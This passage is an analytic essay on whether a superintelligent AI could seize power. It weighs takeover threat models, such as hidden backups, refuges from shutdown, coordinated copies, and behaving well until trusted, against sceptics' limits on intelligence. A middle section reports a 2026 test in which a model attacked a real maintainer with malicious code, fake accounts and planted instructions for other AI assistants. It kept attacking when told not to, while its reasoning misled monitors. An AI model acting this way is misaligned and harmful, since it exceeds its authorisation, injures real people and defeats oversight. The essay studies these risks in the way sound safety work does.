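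Ricón's discussion of AlphaFold suggests how an AI's reasoning could be alien to people while its main steps stayed clear. A person with enough paper and time could do every multiplication that AlphaFold performs and arrive at the correct shape of a protein. They would not understand at any stage why the protein folds that way, but they could still recognise the answer and use it.

A plan for gaining power might be similar. An AI might choose a supplier because of a pattern across millions of transactions that nobody could put into words, but people would still see a company buying equipment. Defenders can often act on the visible step alone, as a bank does when it requires two signatures.

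This works only if people can recognise the steps as part of a plan. On Nintil, Ricón quotes a scenario by the AI researcher John Wentworth in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully heated room, and a few days later civil war breaks out in Brazil through a chain of apparent accidents. Nobody would have seen a reason to stop the first step. Ricón is very sceptical that anything could model the world accurately enough to plan this without simulating it molecule by molecule. But he expects unpleasant surprises in computer code, where cause and effect are reliable enough for long chains of odd steps to work. If he is right, alien reasoning would mostly help an AI choose well among familiar actions, except inside computers, where the actions themselves might be strange.

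### Which human limits a digital mind escapes

Computers already have several of the advantages of Ricón's imaginary telepathic company. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with computing power. The table lists each with the human limit it removes and something that would still constrain the AI.

| Advantage | Human limit it removes | What still holds the AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | People read and speak only a few words a second | Machines, deliveries and other people keep their own pace |
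| Fast internal processing | Nobody can speed up a brain by adding hardware | Extra computing power may bring smaller and smaller gains |
| Large memory | People hold a handful of items in mind and forget most of what they read | Stored information can be false or out of date |
| Freedom to change computers | A mind dies with its body | It needs another computer that is powerful enough |
| Perfect copying | An expert takes decades to raise and train | Every copy needs computing power and has the same blind spots |
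| Direct sharing of experience | People have to teach one another through words and practice | Watching somebody else's actions may not reveal what caused the result |

Ricón gives his imaginary staff the advantages of processing speed and memory, and their telepathy is close to direct sharing. Leaving aside whether enough speed amounts to better thinking, these advantages mostly let an AI do familiar work faster and with fewer misunderstandings.

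An AI's ability to copy itself and move between computers changes the situation more, because it removes the risk of death or prison that has always restrained hostile people. An AI with a hidden backup could lose every running copy and start again, so it could make attempts that would be suicidal for a person. It could also have one copy learn a trade and then run ten thousand copies of that one. If those copies were defeated, the AI would keep their experience, whereas an army that loses a battle normally loses its most experienced soldiers too.

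Genewein and colleagues also mention some drawbacks of digital minds. Biological brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, and a digital mind has to convert signals back and forth to deal with the physical world. They also cite an argument from Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people have to form deep models of the world and of each other because they can take in and pass on very little information compared with what goes on inside their heads. A machine that can just take in the data may never need such models. If so, high bandwidth could leave an AI worse at understanding people, which would matter a lot if it depended on recruiting them. Today's models seem to have picked up many human concepts from human writing, but Genewein and colleagues think it unclear whether that is enough.

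### Small forces that conquered large ones

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three historical conquests to argue that an AI might take over with only a moderate lead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, with an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, with a few thousand Portuguese at most, seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade. These men were as human as their opponents, but they had better ships and weapons, more experience of this sort of war and a good deal of cunning.

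Historians object that the small forces were not so small. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses that the Spaniards were vastly outnumbered by their own native allies. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities, which had their own grievances against the Aztecs, fought in the final siege. Without these allies, Cortés would probably have died before it began. The Aztecs had driven him out of the capital the year before, killing many of his men, and Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Disease also helped the Spaniards greatly. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new ruler within months. In Peru an epidemic, perhaps also smallpox, had probably killed the previous emperor and so set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

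Disease counts against the comparison, because an AI would not benefit from an accidental epidemic. But disease explains little about Afonso's success, since his opponents had gunpowder and had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. This objection therefore affects his case the least of the three, though his case also resembles a takeover less than the others do, because the Portuguese took ports rather than empires.

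The 500 Spanish soldiers could not have conquered Mexico alone, but Karnofsky doesn't expect AIs to act alone either. He expects them to recruit people through deception, threats and genuine offers. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to side with the Spanish, who looked like useful allies in a local war, and few of them could have foreseen that the whole region would end up under Spanish rule. A government or company that made a deal with a capable AI to get ahead of a rival might be in much the same position.

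These three expeditions are famous because they succeeded, though, and a fair estimate of an invader's chances should count the failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and four of them eventually reached Mexico alive. The Aztecs also had no way to attack the invaders' home country, whereas people know where most of the large data centres are and could cut off their electricity.

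### What AIs did in a 2026 test

There is now some direct evidence about the methods AIs choose when they go beyond what people have allowed. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026. The exercise used several models with access to the open internet and some of their safety filters turned off. In ten runs, an AI took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

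The worst case involved Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attack did no real-world harm. The model also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

People had done nearly all of this before. In the XZ Utils affair, which came to light in 2024, somebody spent a couple of years gaining the trust of a volunteer who maintained widely used software, while apparently fake accounts complained that he was too slow. Mythos 5 tried a cruder version during a single exercise.

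Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined why the model carried out the attack. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had said that its targets were simulated characters. The researchers took a summary of its work from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with sixteen edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

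Its reasoning was recognizably human. When asked whether the maintainer was real, for example, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI assistant showed the maintainer to be an invention of the test's designers, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and people also talk themselves into things this way. It still makes oversight harder, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning finds an innocent explanation there. AISI reported more generally in December 2026 that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they will do.

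A smaller case from October supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about agents in another organisation's safety test that probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

These incidents support the claim that AIs will use known methods when those methods look good enough. They provide less evidence about whether known methods would be enough to win. The attack on the software project failed, and Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise and showed no sign of any larger ambition. Mythos 5 is also not a superintelligence, so its choice of methods is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would choose. Investigators mostly find what they know how to recognise, so a list of known incidents will always lean towards familiar methods.

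### Switching off the servers

All these AIs would run on computers that people could unplug. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for them, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He expects the AIs to behave well while people give them more and more work, just as a population planning a revolt avoids isolated attacks that would fail. By the time they act, they would need somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent servers for them, they might keep running on a company's own machines while everything looked normal to its staff, or they might make a deal with a government. The refuge wouldn't have to be strong enough to win a war. Small countries survive beside much larger ones because attacking them wouldn't be worth it, and it might be far from obvious how dangerous the AIs were.

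Karnofsky thinks restricting the number of AIs wouldn't remove the problem. If computers were plentiful and AIs scarce, a single escaped AI would have a great deal of unused computing power to expand into. He compares this to dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks, an image he takes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk.

Ricón is more hopeful about switching an AI off. A large model doesn't fit on an ordinary computer. GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, and a model spread over thousands of home computers would be slow because its parts would have to keep sending results across the internet. An AI's only good places to copy itself to are big data centres, and a handful of companies own most of those. If these companies guard their data centres well, Ricón argues, it hardly matters that everybody else's computers are insecure.

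Shulman reviewed the essay and thought Ricón had underestimated how well an AI could run on scattered machines. Another reviewer sent Ricón a study that simulated training large models over the internet. Training was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower, even with the machines in eight cities on three continents. Ricón replied that the study used expensive specialised chips, whose owners would be more careful than most people. That answer was fair in 2022, but it gets weaker as such chips spread to more owners. Li and Bye estimate that by the end of 2027 the industry will have made enough of them to run a very large population of agents.

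People would also have to be willing to use the off switch. Turning off one misbehaving model in a laboratory causes almost no disruption, but turning off the systems that run a country's payments, deliveries and hospitals might itself cause a disaster. Officials would also have to decide based on evidence that the AIs were trying to keep ambiguous. So the off switch is a good defence while AIs are few and easy to do without, but it becomes less useful as people hand over more jobs to them.

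### Would the copies cooperate?

Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate and says little about how, except that they could do something as simple as email each other. This may be the most questionable part of his case. Conspirators need to find each other and know whom they can trust, all while being watched by the people they are plotting against. Most slave revolts failed, partly because of this difficulty.

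AIs might coordinate more easily than people do. Copies of one program can predict each other well, because each can work out what it would do in the other's place. But their owners could use the same methods. If an AI can prove its intentions to another AI by exposing its inner workings, a company can demand the same proof. If AIs recruit one another by message, an investigator can pose as a recruit. A company can also run a million copies in a simulation to see which would join a plot.

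Identical copies don't automatically share an interest. They are perfect allies if they all want the same state of the world, but if each wants to keep itself running, they may have to compete for the means to do so. Genewein and colleagues think that a society of superintelligences might consist of huge, almost uniform collectives with extreme internal cooperation, but that it might equally be a mixture of very different systems that deal with each other through something like a market. Karnofsky's argument fits the collectives much better than the mixture. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 treated the other AIs it came across as targets to trick, much as it treated the maintainer.

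None of this shows that coordination would fail. A takeover might need only the copies of one model run by one company, which are the AIs most likely to share goals. But those copies would be a smaller force than all the AIs in the world. Anyone who counts all the world's agents to show how outnumbered humanity would be should explain why those agents would all be on one side.

### Rival AIs

If many companies and governments have powerful AIs, perhaps no single AI could overcome the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new military technology. But he doesn't think it holds when the AIs have more in common with each other than with people, because then what matters is the AIs' combined strength against that of humans.

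Even if AIs hated each other, their rivalry might not protect humans. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas also fought each other. In 1520, Cortés's rivals sent an army under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and persuaded most of the men to join him. In Peru, Pizarro's faction fought a civil war against the faction of his partner, Diego de Almagro, and both leaders were killed. The Incas gained little from the war because Spaniards would rule whichever side won.

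Rivalry between AIs could help people. An AI that planned to build up its strength unnoticed for years would run the risk that somebody would create a stronger AI with different goals in the meantime. That risk would push it to act early, when it was less prepared and people were more likely to catch it. Rivals could also expose each other's plots to win favour with their owners. How much this would help depends on whether at least some of the strong AIs reliably work for people, and on what defenders could do with those AIs.

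## The view that intelligence gives only limited power

People could better resist a hostile AI if they could use AI themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think this is one reason to expect people to stay in charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They count AI as another such tool, and therefore see no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI.

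Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute that greater ability must lead to power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anybody does, so they rely on giving it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what any system can do, using audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market plunges.

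In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction, Katja Grace gives an example of how people could keep up with independent AIs by using AI tools. An independent AI that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. She expects independent AIs to keep an advantage mainly in quick exchanges, where a person loses time by reaching for a tool. That delay hardly matters in a large decision that takes weeks.

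This comparison works only if people can trust their tools not to work against them. If the hostile AI is the most capable model in existence, its opponents have to defend themselves with weaker models or with copies of that same AI.

### Power that comes from position

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of ordinary ability living in the United States today. Alice could spend a whole day fetching water, whereas Bob can order drinks from another continent. Nearly all of Bob's advantage comes from other people, who made discoveries, passed them on and developed ways of working together. Within a single society, intelligence seems to bring fairly modest rewards. Grace notes that Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world", and reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

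One objection is that people are too alike for us to learn much from comparing them. Grace answers with the example of chess, where the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. Estimates of the gap between an amateur and somebody moving at random run from 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is wide by comparison. But her evidence is about individual people, who can't make a million copies of themselves as an AI might.

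Her argument is strongest against a lone AI that is somewhat cleverer than any person. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously quick mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Someone twice as clever as everybody else can get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, if somebody pays them, but they don't get technology that is twice as good. Grace thinks people may well not pay AIs, which don't need wages to keep working, so the money would go to the AIs' owners. AIs might also lack the legal rights, allies and reputation for honesty that people rely on when they trade or seek office.

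This view is less reassuring about hundreds of millions of AIs. Grace accepts that a group the size of a society could achieve what a society can, and she guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. Such a group would still start without property or official positions, but it could try to steal them, or people could hand them over. Grace mentions the risk that AIs would win power by movingly claiming to be an oppressed minority.

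Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be careful about what they hand over to AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run something important. This would weed out clumsy systems, but a hostile AI that understood this would behave well until it was given important work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's insides and use other AIs to check it. It is not known how well those checks would work on a system far more capable than its examiners.

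Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working. That is good evidence about the economy, but a takeover wouldn't need AI in every factory. Control of a few data centres, AI companies and armies might be enough. AI companies are likely to be among the quickest to adopt their own products, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a big omission when the question is what a hostile AI could do.

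### Outcomes too noisy to predict

Some outcomes depend so much on chance, or on facts nobody can collect, that no forecaster could get them right. Narayanan and Kapoor use "irreducible error" for the error that remains in even the best possible forecast. They think trained people are already close to this limit in forecasting elections and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They make the testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better at either. Scott Alexander objected that human evolution didn't select for forecasting, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they meant trained teams with good tools, and that the limit moves when, for example, polling improves.

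A system can be impossible to forecast even if it involves no chance. Suppose the system's state is a number between 0 and 1. Every day, the number is multiplied by ten and loses the digit in front of the decimal point. If it starts at 0.31415926…, it is 0.1415926… the next day and 0.415926… the day after.

A forecaster who knows this rule perfectly, but has measured the starting number to only four decimal places, knows that it begins 0.3141. The forecaster can then predict three decimal places of tomorrow's number, two of the next day's, one of the day after that, and none on the fourth day. Measuring ten times more precisely adds one decimal place, and so one more day of forecast. Measuring a billion times more precisely adds nine days. A forecast for a year ahead would require more than 360 decimal places, which no instrument could supply.

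Errors in most real chaotic systems grow more slowly than this, but the pattern is similar. If a small error *e* doubles every *d* days and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Cutting *e* to a tenth adds about 3.3 × *d* days, however small *e* already was. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement adds less than a week. Weather is even harder to predict because its smallest disturbances grow fastest, and meteorologists generally expect day-by-day forecasts to fail after about two weeks, however good the instruments are. Grace therefore doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

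Human affairs may be similar. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues mainly that AIs have no drive to dominate anyone, but also that more thinking brings smaller and smaller gains in the real world. From crime statistics and income data, an AI might find rough patterns in where crimes happen. It could not predict who will commit which crime, or when, because nobody has reliable data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances.

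But an attacker may not need forecasts like that. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it makes money over thousands of spins because the odds slightly favour it. Similarly, a fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't need to know who will answer. Noise does the most harm to long plans in which each step depends on exactly how the last one turned out. So noise is a better argument against the strange, elaborate strategies that some people fear than against an AI that tries many simple things and keeps whatever works.

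Chaos can also help someone who can intervene in a system as well as observe it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, quotes a saying that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." In the example above, someone who knows the first five decimals can choose the leading digit four days ahead by nudging today's number by less than 0.0001. The nudge can be this small because the system magnifies it. This works only if the controller can measure that finely and nobody else is nudging the system, and neither condition is likely to hold in a country's politics.

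### Experiments at the world's pace

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but they took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a chess program can lose a million practice games without hurting anybody, while cars have to be fairly safe before each new round of practice. They expect AI to be similarly slow to gain any knowledge that requires experiments on people, such as the effects of drugs and economic policies, because societies won't let AI companies scale up those experiments quickly.

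Heylighen adds that AI's recent leap came from knowledge that billions of people had gathered over millennia by observing and testing the world. AI developers could harvest this knowledge from the internet, but they can do that only once. He argues that an AI that rewrites its own code may think faster, but it doesn't learn any new facts about the outside world by doing so. Grace imagines a brief golden age of science, after which progress is very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, "e.g. not in medicine".

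The usual reply is that better minds need fewer experiments, which can save far more time than thinking faster. If a project takes ten years, with one year of thinking and nine of waiting for results, an infinitely fast thinker who ran the same experiments would still need nine years. Someone who chose experiments so well that fewer than half of them were necessary could finish in about four.

Researchers could test this kind of skill in AI research. An AI and a group of human experts would each design experiments and draw conclusions, but the same coding program would run all the experiments, so programming ability would give neither side an advantage. The side that reached good answers with the least computing power would win.

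A win for the AI would undermine the claim that only experience of the physical world can teach good judgment about experiments, at least in AI research. But that field is a favourable one for AI, because its experiments run on computers and models have read a huge amount about them. The test would also measure computing power rather than time, and choosing better experiments doesn't make cells divide faster. Heylighen, citing Kirgis and colleagues (2026), says that AI agents still seem to do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

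Any mind also needs some minimum amount of evidence. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, whose method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average across all the worlds that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, but even AIXI has to learn from observations. Nobody knows how far human scientists are from that ideal, so we can't infer from the minimum how much less evidence a superintelligence would need than they do.

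### Limits from mathematics and physics

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any mind under the heading "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Signals can't travel faster than light. Erasing information takes energy, and a finite space can hold only a limited amount of information. Measurements are never perfectly exact. Some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be built with finite resources. Logic also sets limits, since a given set of axioms can't prove every true mathematical statement, and no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop.

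These limits are certain, but most are too loose to protect anyone. Light reaches the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's AI chips use tens of millions of times as much for a single arithmetic operation. One operation involves many bits, but chips could still become far more efficient. Genewein and colleagues say that their list doesn't easily settle whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

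The limits on computation look more restrictive. In many problems, the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. Heylighen's example is chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game. This gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that an AI trying to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would face a far harder problem, because it would have to plan for endless threats such as termites, rust and software bugs, and then for how its precautions affect one another.

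Heylighen's own example shows the weakness of his argument, because chess programs beat every human alive without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point against Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, who had argued that some mathematics would always be too hard for computers while mentioning their success at chess and Go. Heylighen also says that language models avoid the explosion of possibilities by considering only plausible next steps. So his argument rules out an AI that finds the best of all possible plans, but not one that finds a good enough plan.

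Gwern breaks the argument from computational difficulty into steps and disputes nearly all of them. The argument assumes, first, that an AI needs exact answers. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but by 2007 people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes stuck to the floor.

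Computer security is an example closer to a conflict. Much encryption relies on how hard it is to factor very large numbers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency mostly avoided this problem. It intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, tapped cables, stole keys and used flaws that nobody else had noticed. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is often one of the least important parts of a system's security. The agency's methods are all known, so a hostile AI wouldn't need to break a mathematical limit or invent a new kind of attack.

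A commenter in a forum discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* thought it went too far. The commenter argued that computers can sort lists quickly, which is strong evidence that sorting is easy, and that the computation needed to simulate quantum mechanics grows very fast, which is strong evidence that simulating it is hard. This is a fair reason to doubt particular feats, such as designing nanomachines without a laboratory, but it doesn't limit AI in general.

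Gwern's most important reply is that a small advantage can grow over repeated contests. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and a leading program of 2016 had a rating of 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If no game is drawn, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A small edge can also grow for an investor or a shipping company, because the winner of each round often starts the next one with more.

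This holds for contests in which the stronger side can recover from occasional losses. If a secret plan has twenty steps, each with a 94% chance of success, and a single failure exposes the plan, it works only 29% of the time. Whether small edges add up to near-certain victory or near-certain exposure therefore depends on how damaging a failure is. An AI would be more like the chess program if it had hidden backups, and more like the conspirator if its owners could shut it down at the first sign of trouble.

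### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a middle position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed from economics, where an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little if it has run out of planes. He suggested asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else is holding the task back.

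Amodei's list of other factors largely matches the sceptics' arguments. Processes in the outside world take time, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, people and their laws impose constraints, and physics sets absolute limits. Particle physicists, for example, have too little accelerator data to choose between their many clever theories. But Amodei expected greater intelligence to help overcome many of these obstacles over time, for instance through better experiments or new instruments. He guessed that millions of copies of an AI cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner, working ten to a hundred times as fast as a human, could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That is a speed-up of about ten times, which is far less than the number and speed of the copies would suggest but still enormous.

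Amodei was writing about AI that helps people. He assumed it would obey laws and avoid harming anyone, and said that an AI which did otherwise belonged to a discussion of risks. His framework leads to different conclusions for a hostile AI. A new medicine takes years to reach patients partly because its makers have to show that it is safe, a step that someone who wants to do harm can skip. But a legitimate researcher can openly order equipment, hire staff and ask colleagues for help. A hostile AI would have to hide or lie about what it was doing, which slows the physical work that is already the bottleneck. It is hard to say which effect is larger in general, because hiding is easy when the work consists of writing code and much harder when it requires a building full of machines.

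### Limits that people could give away

Critics of the "normal technology" view object to its inference from slow change to safety. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The post nevertheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right precisely because AI is not normal, since this would make it especially dangerous to slow down one's own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

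The other main dispute is about self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't escape them by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves runaway self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

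The words "and should be" matter because the limits that would hinder a takeover are mostly arrangements between people, not fixed limits like the speed of light. These arrangements determine who can move money, who has access to a laboratory and who can order a military strike. A company or government that wants to beat a rival may relax them because they slow it down. To that extent, the defence the sceptics describe depends on people maintaining it.

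Even limits that nobody can relax apply to both sides. Neither Cortés nor the Aztecs could forecast the weather or solve hard mathematical problems quickly. In a conflict, an AI only has to do better than its opponents, so showing that it would not be all-powerful doesn't show that people would beat it. Grace herself lists competitive tasks among those where AI could far outperform people, because doing better than the opponent always helps. Both sides have AI in the stalemate she imagines, where "incredible virtual prosecutors" face equally incredible virtual defence lawyers.

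Grace also says that whether AIs could take over the world depends on how much thinking they could do in total and how much of it they could direct at taking power. They probably couldn't if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. Li and Bye's estimate of the AI workforce that chips could support by the end of 2027 falls between these extremes, though it measures hours rather than skill. Grace concluded in 2022 that worrying about AI was reasonable, but that she did not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

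## Whether any strategy is beyond human understanding

A chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner will never understand why the air is cold. Whether a superintelligence could put people in the same position depends on what people can learn, so the limits on AI's abilities that Grace and other sceptics describe don't settle the question. A strategy would be beyond human understanding only if people still couldn't understand it after it had worked and someone had patiently explained it. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks no such strategy can exist.

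### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch splits the argument into one part about hardware and another about software.

The hardware half starts from a machine Alan Turing imagined in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a paper tape by following simple rules. He showed that one such machine, given the right instructions, can carry out any calculation that any other can. Real computers have limited memory and eventually break down, but as Deutsch says in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, this makes no difference to jobs within those limits. Even the chip in his washing machine is universal in this sense, because it could run any program if it had enough extra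 memory and time.

Deutsch thinks the same is true of a human brain. He points out in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast, that people can follow Turing's rules by doing mental arithmetic, so a brain must be able to calculate anything Turing's machine can, and no known kind of computer can calculate more. As hardware, a brain and an AI's computer therefore differ only in speed and memory, and people can add both. Deutsch considers himself cleverer with his computer than without it. If somebody builds hardware that thinks faster than a brain, he told Patel, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

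The software half concerns the program a brain runs. People guess at explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones, and Deutsch sees no point where this has to stop. In his book, he tentatively assumes that this ability arrived in a single jump, with no higher level for an AI to reach. The astronomer Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond people, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replied that this amounts to saying part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

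He applies the argument to superintelligence in Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, where he says that "there can't be anything beyond explanation". By this argument, an AI might think faster than people, but it could not have ideas that they couldn't understand. Discussing whether chatbots can be creative in the same conversation, he said that he would be wrong if programs like ChatGPT proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An AI did prove it in November 2026, but Deutsch's argument about what people can understand doesn't depend on whether chatbots can be creative.

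### Thoughts a brain might not be built for

The linguist Noam Chomsky takes nearly the opposite view. He distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Rats are good at learning mazes, but nobody can train a rat to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because rats have no concept of a prime number. Chomsky sees no reason why human minds, which also evolved, should be free of such limits. He argues that a mind's abilities and its limits come from the same source. A child can learn a language from scraps of conversation because its brain considers only certain kinds of grammar, which also makes it bad at learning languages with other kinds.

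The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly concluded in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if a mind's structure restricts which concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it can't have. Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, "cognitive closure", in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that theory. McGinn's main example was consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people will never grasp what that property is.

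If McGinn is right, Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural fails, because something can have a good explanation that one species can't reach. The prime-number maze is an example, and it involves nothing supernatural.

Deutsch replies that any such limit would have to be somewhere in the brain. Suppose people lacked special hardware needed to understand some idea, as a few people seem to lack whatever it takes to recognise a tune. That hardware could only be a kind of computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job.

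This reply is a large concession, because an idea that people can understand only with new brain parts is beyond them as they are now. Deutsch also told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons. By that standard, air conditioners aren't beyond chimpanzees either. So universal hardware isn't enough for understanding, and the answer depends on whether the human program limits what people can understand.

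Deutsch admits that his view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute, but he asks for a reason to believe that human understanding has a limit. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, but nobody has a comparable proof that some ideas are beyond people. Without one, he says, supposing that such ideas exist is no better than supposing that a robot replaced his interviewer a minute ago.

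Patel looked for limits on what people can understand. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether those people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless their brains were damaged. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel thought it more likely that people differ in ability, since it's hard to see why anyone would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. Whichever of them is right, when Deutsch says a person can do something, he clearly includes many things that person will never do.

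Cognitive closure has problems too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that animals can't even understand the questions that are beyond them. People can at least ask how a plan beat them. Consciousness is also a poor guide to strategy, because a hostile plan has to work on things like power stations, bank accounts and human bodies, which people already study with a good deal of success. Nobody has produced an example of a strategy that is closed to people, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because anyone who could describe such a strategy in full would already partly understand it.

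### Doing the sums without seeing the point

Ricón's example of a person doing AlphaFold's sums by hand shows that someone can calculate a result without understanding it. Suppose one prediction takes a hundred trillion multiplications, a plausible figure for an ordinary protein. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish in about 32 million years and be no closer to understanding the fold. A mathematician interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain". Anyone who has done that can work out the result again from the idea behind it alone. The person doing the sums cannot, and would have to start them again for another protein.

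The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for arranging Chinese symbols, which produces sensible written answers to questions from people outside. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many of his critics reply that the man, the rulebook and his notes together understand Chinese, but they agree with Searle that the man himself has no idea what the answers mean. Similarly, someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand could produce its plan without understanding it, even if the calculation contained a separate mind that did.

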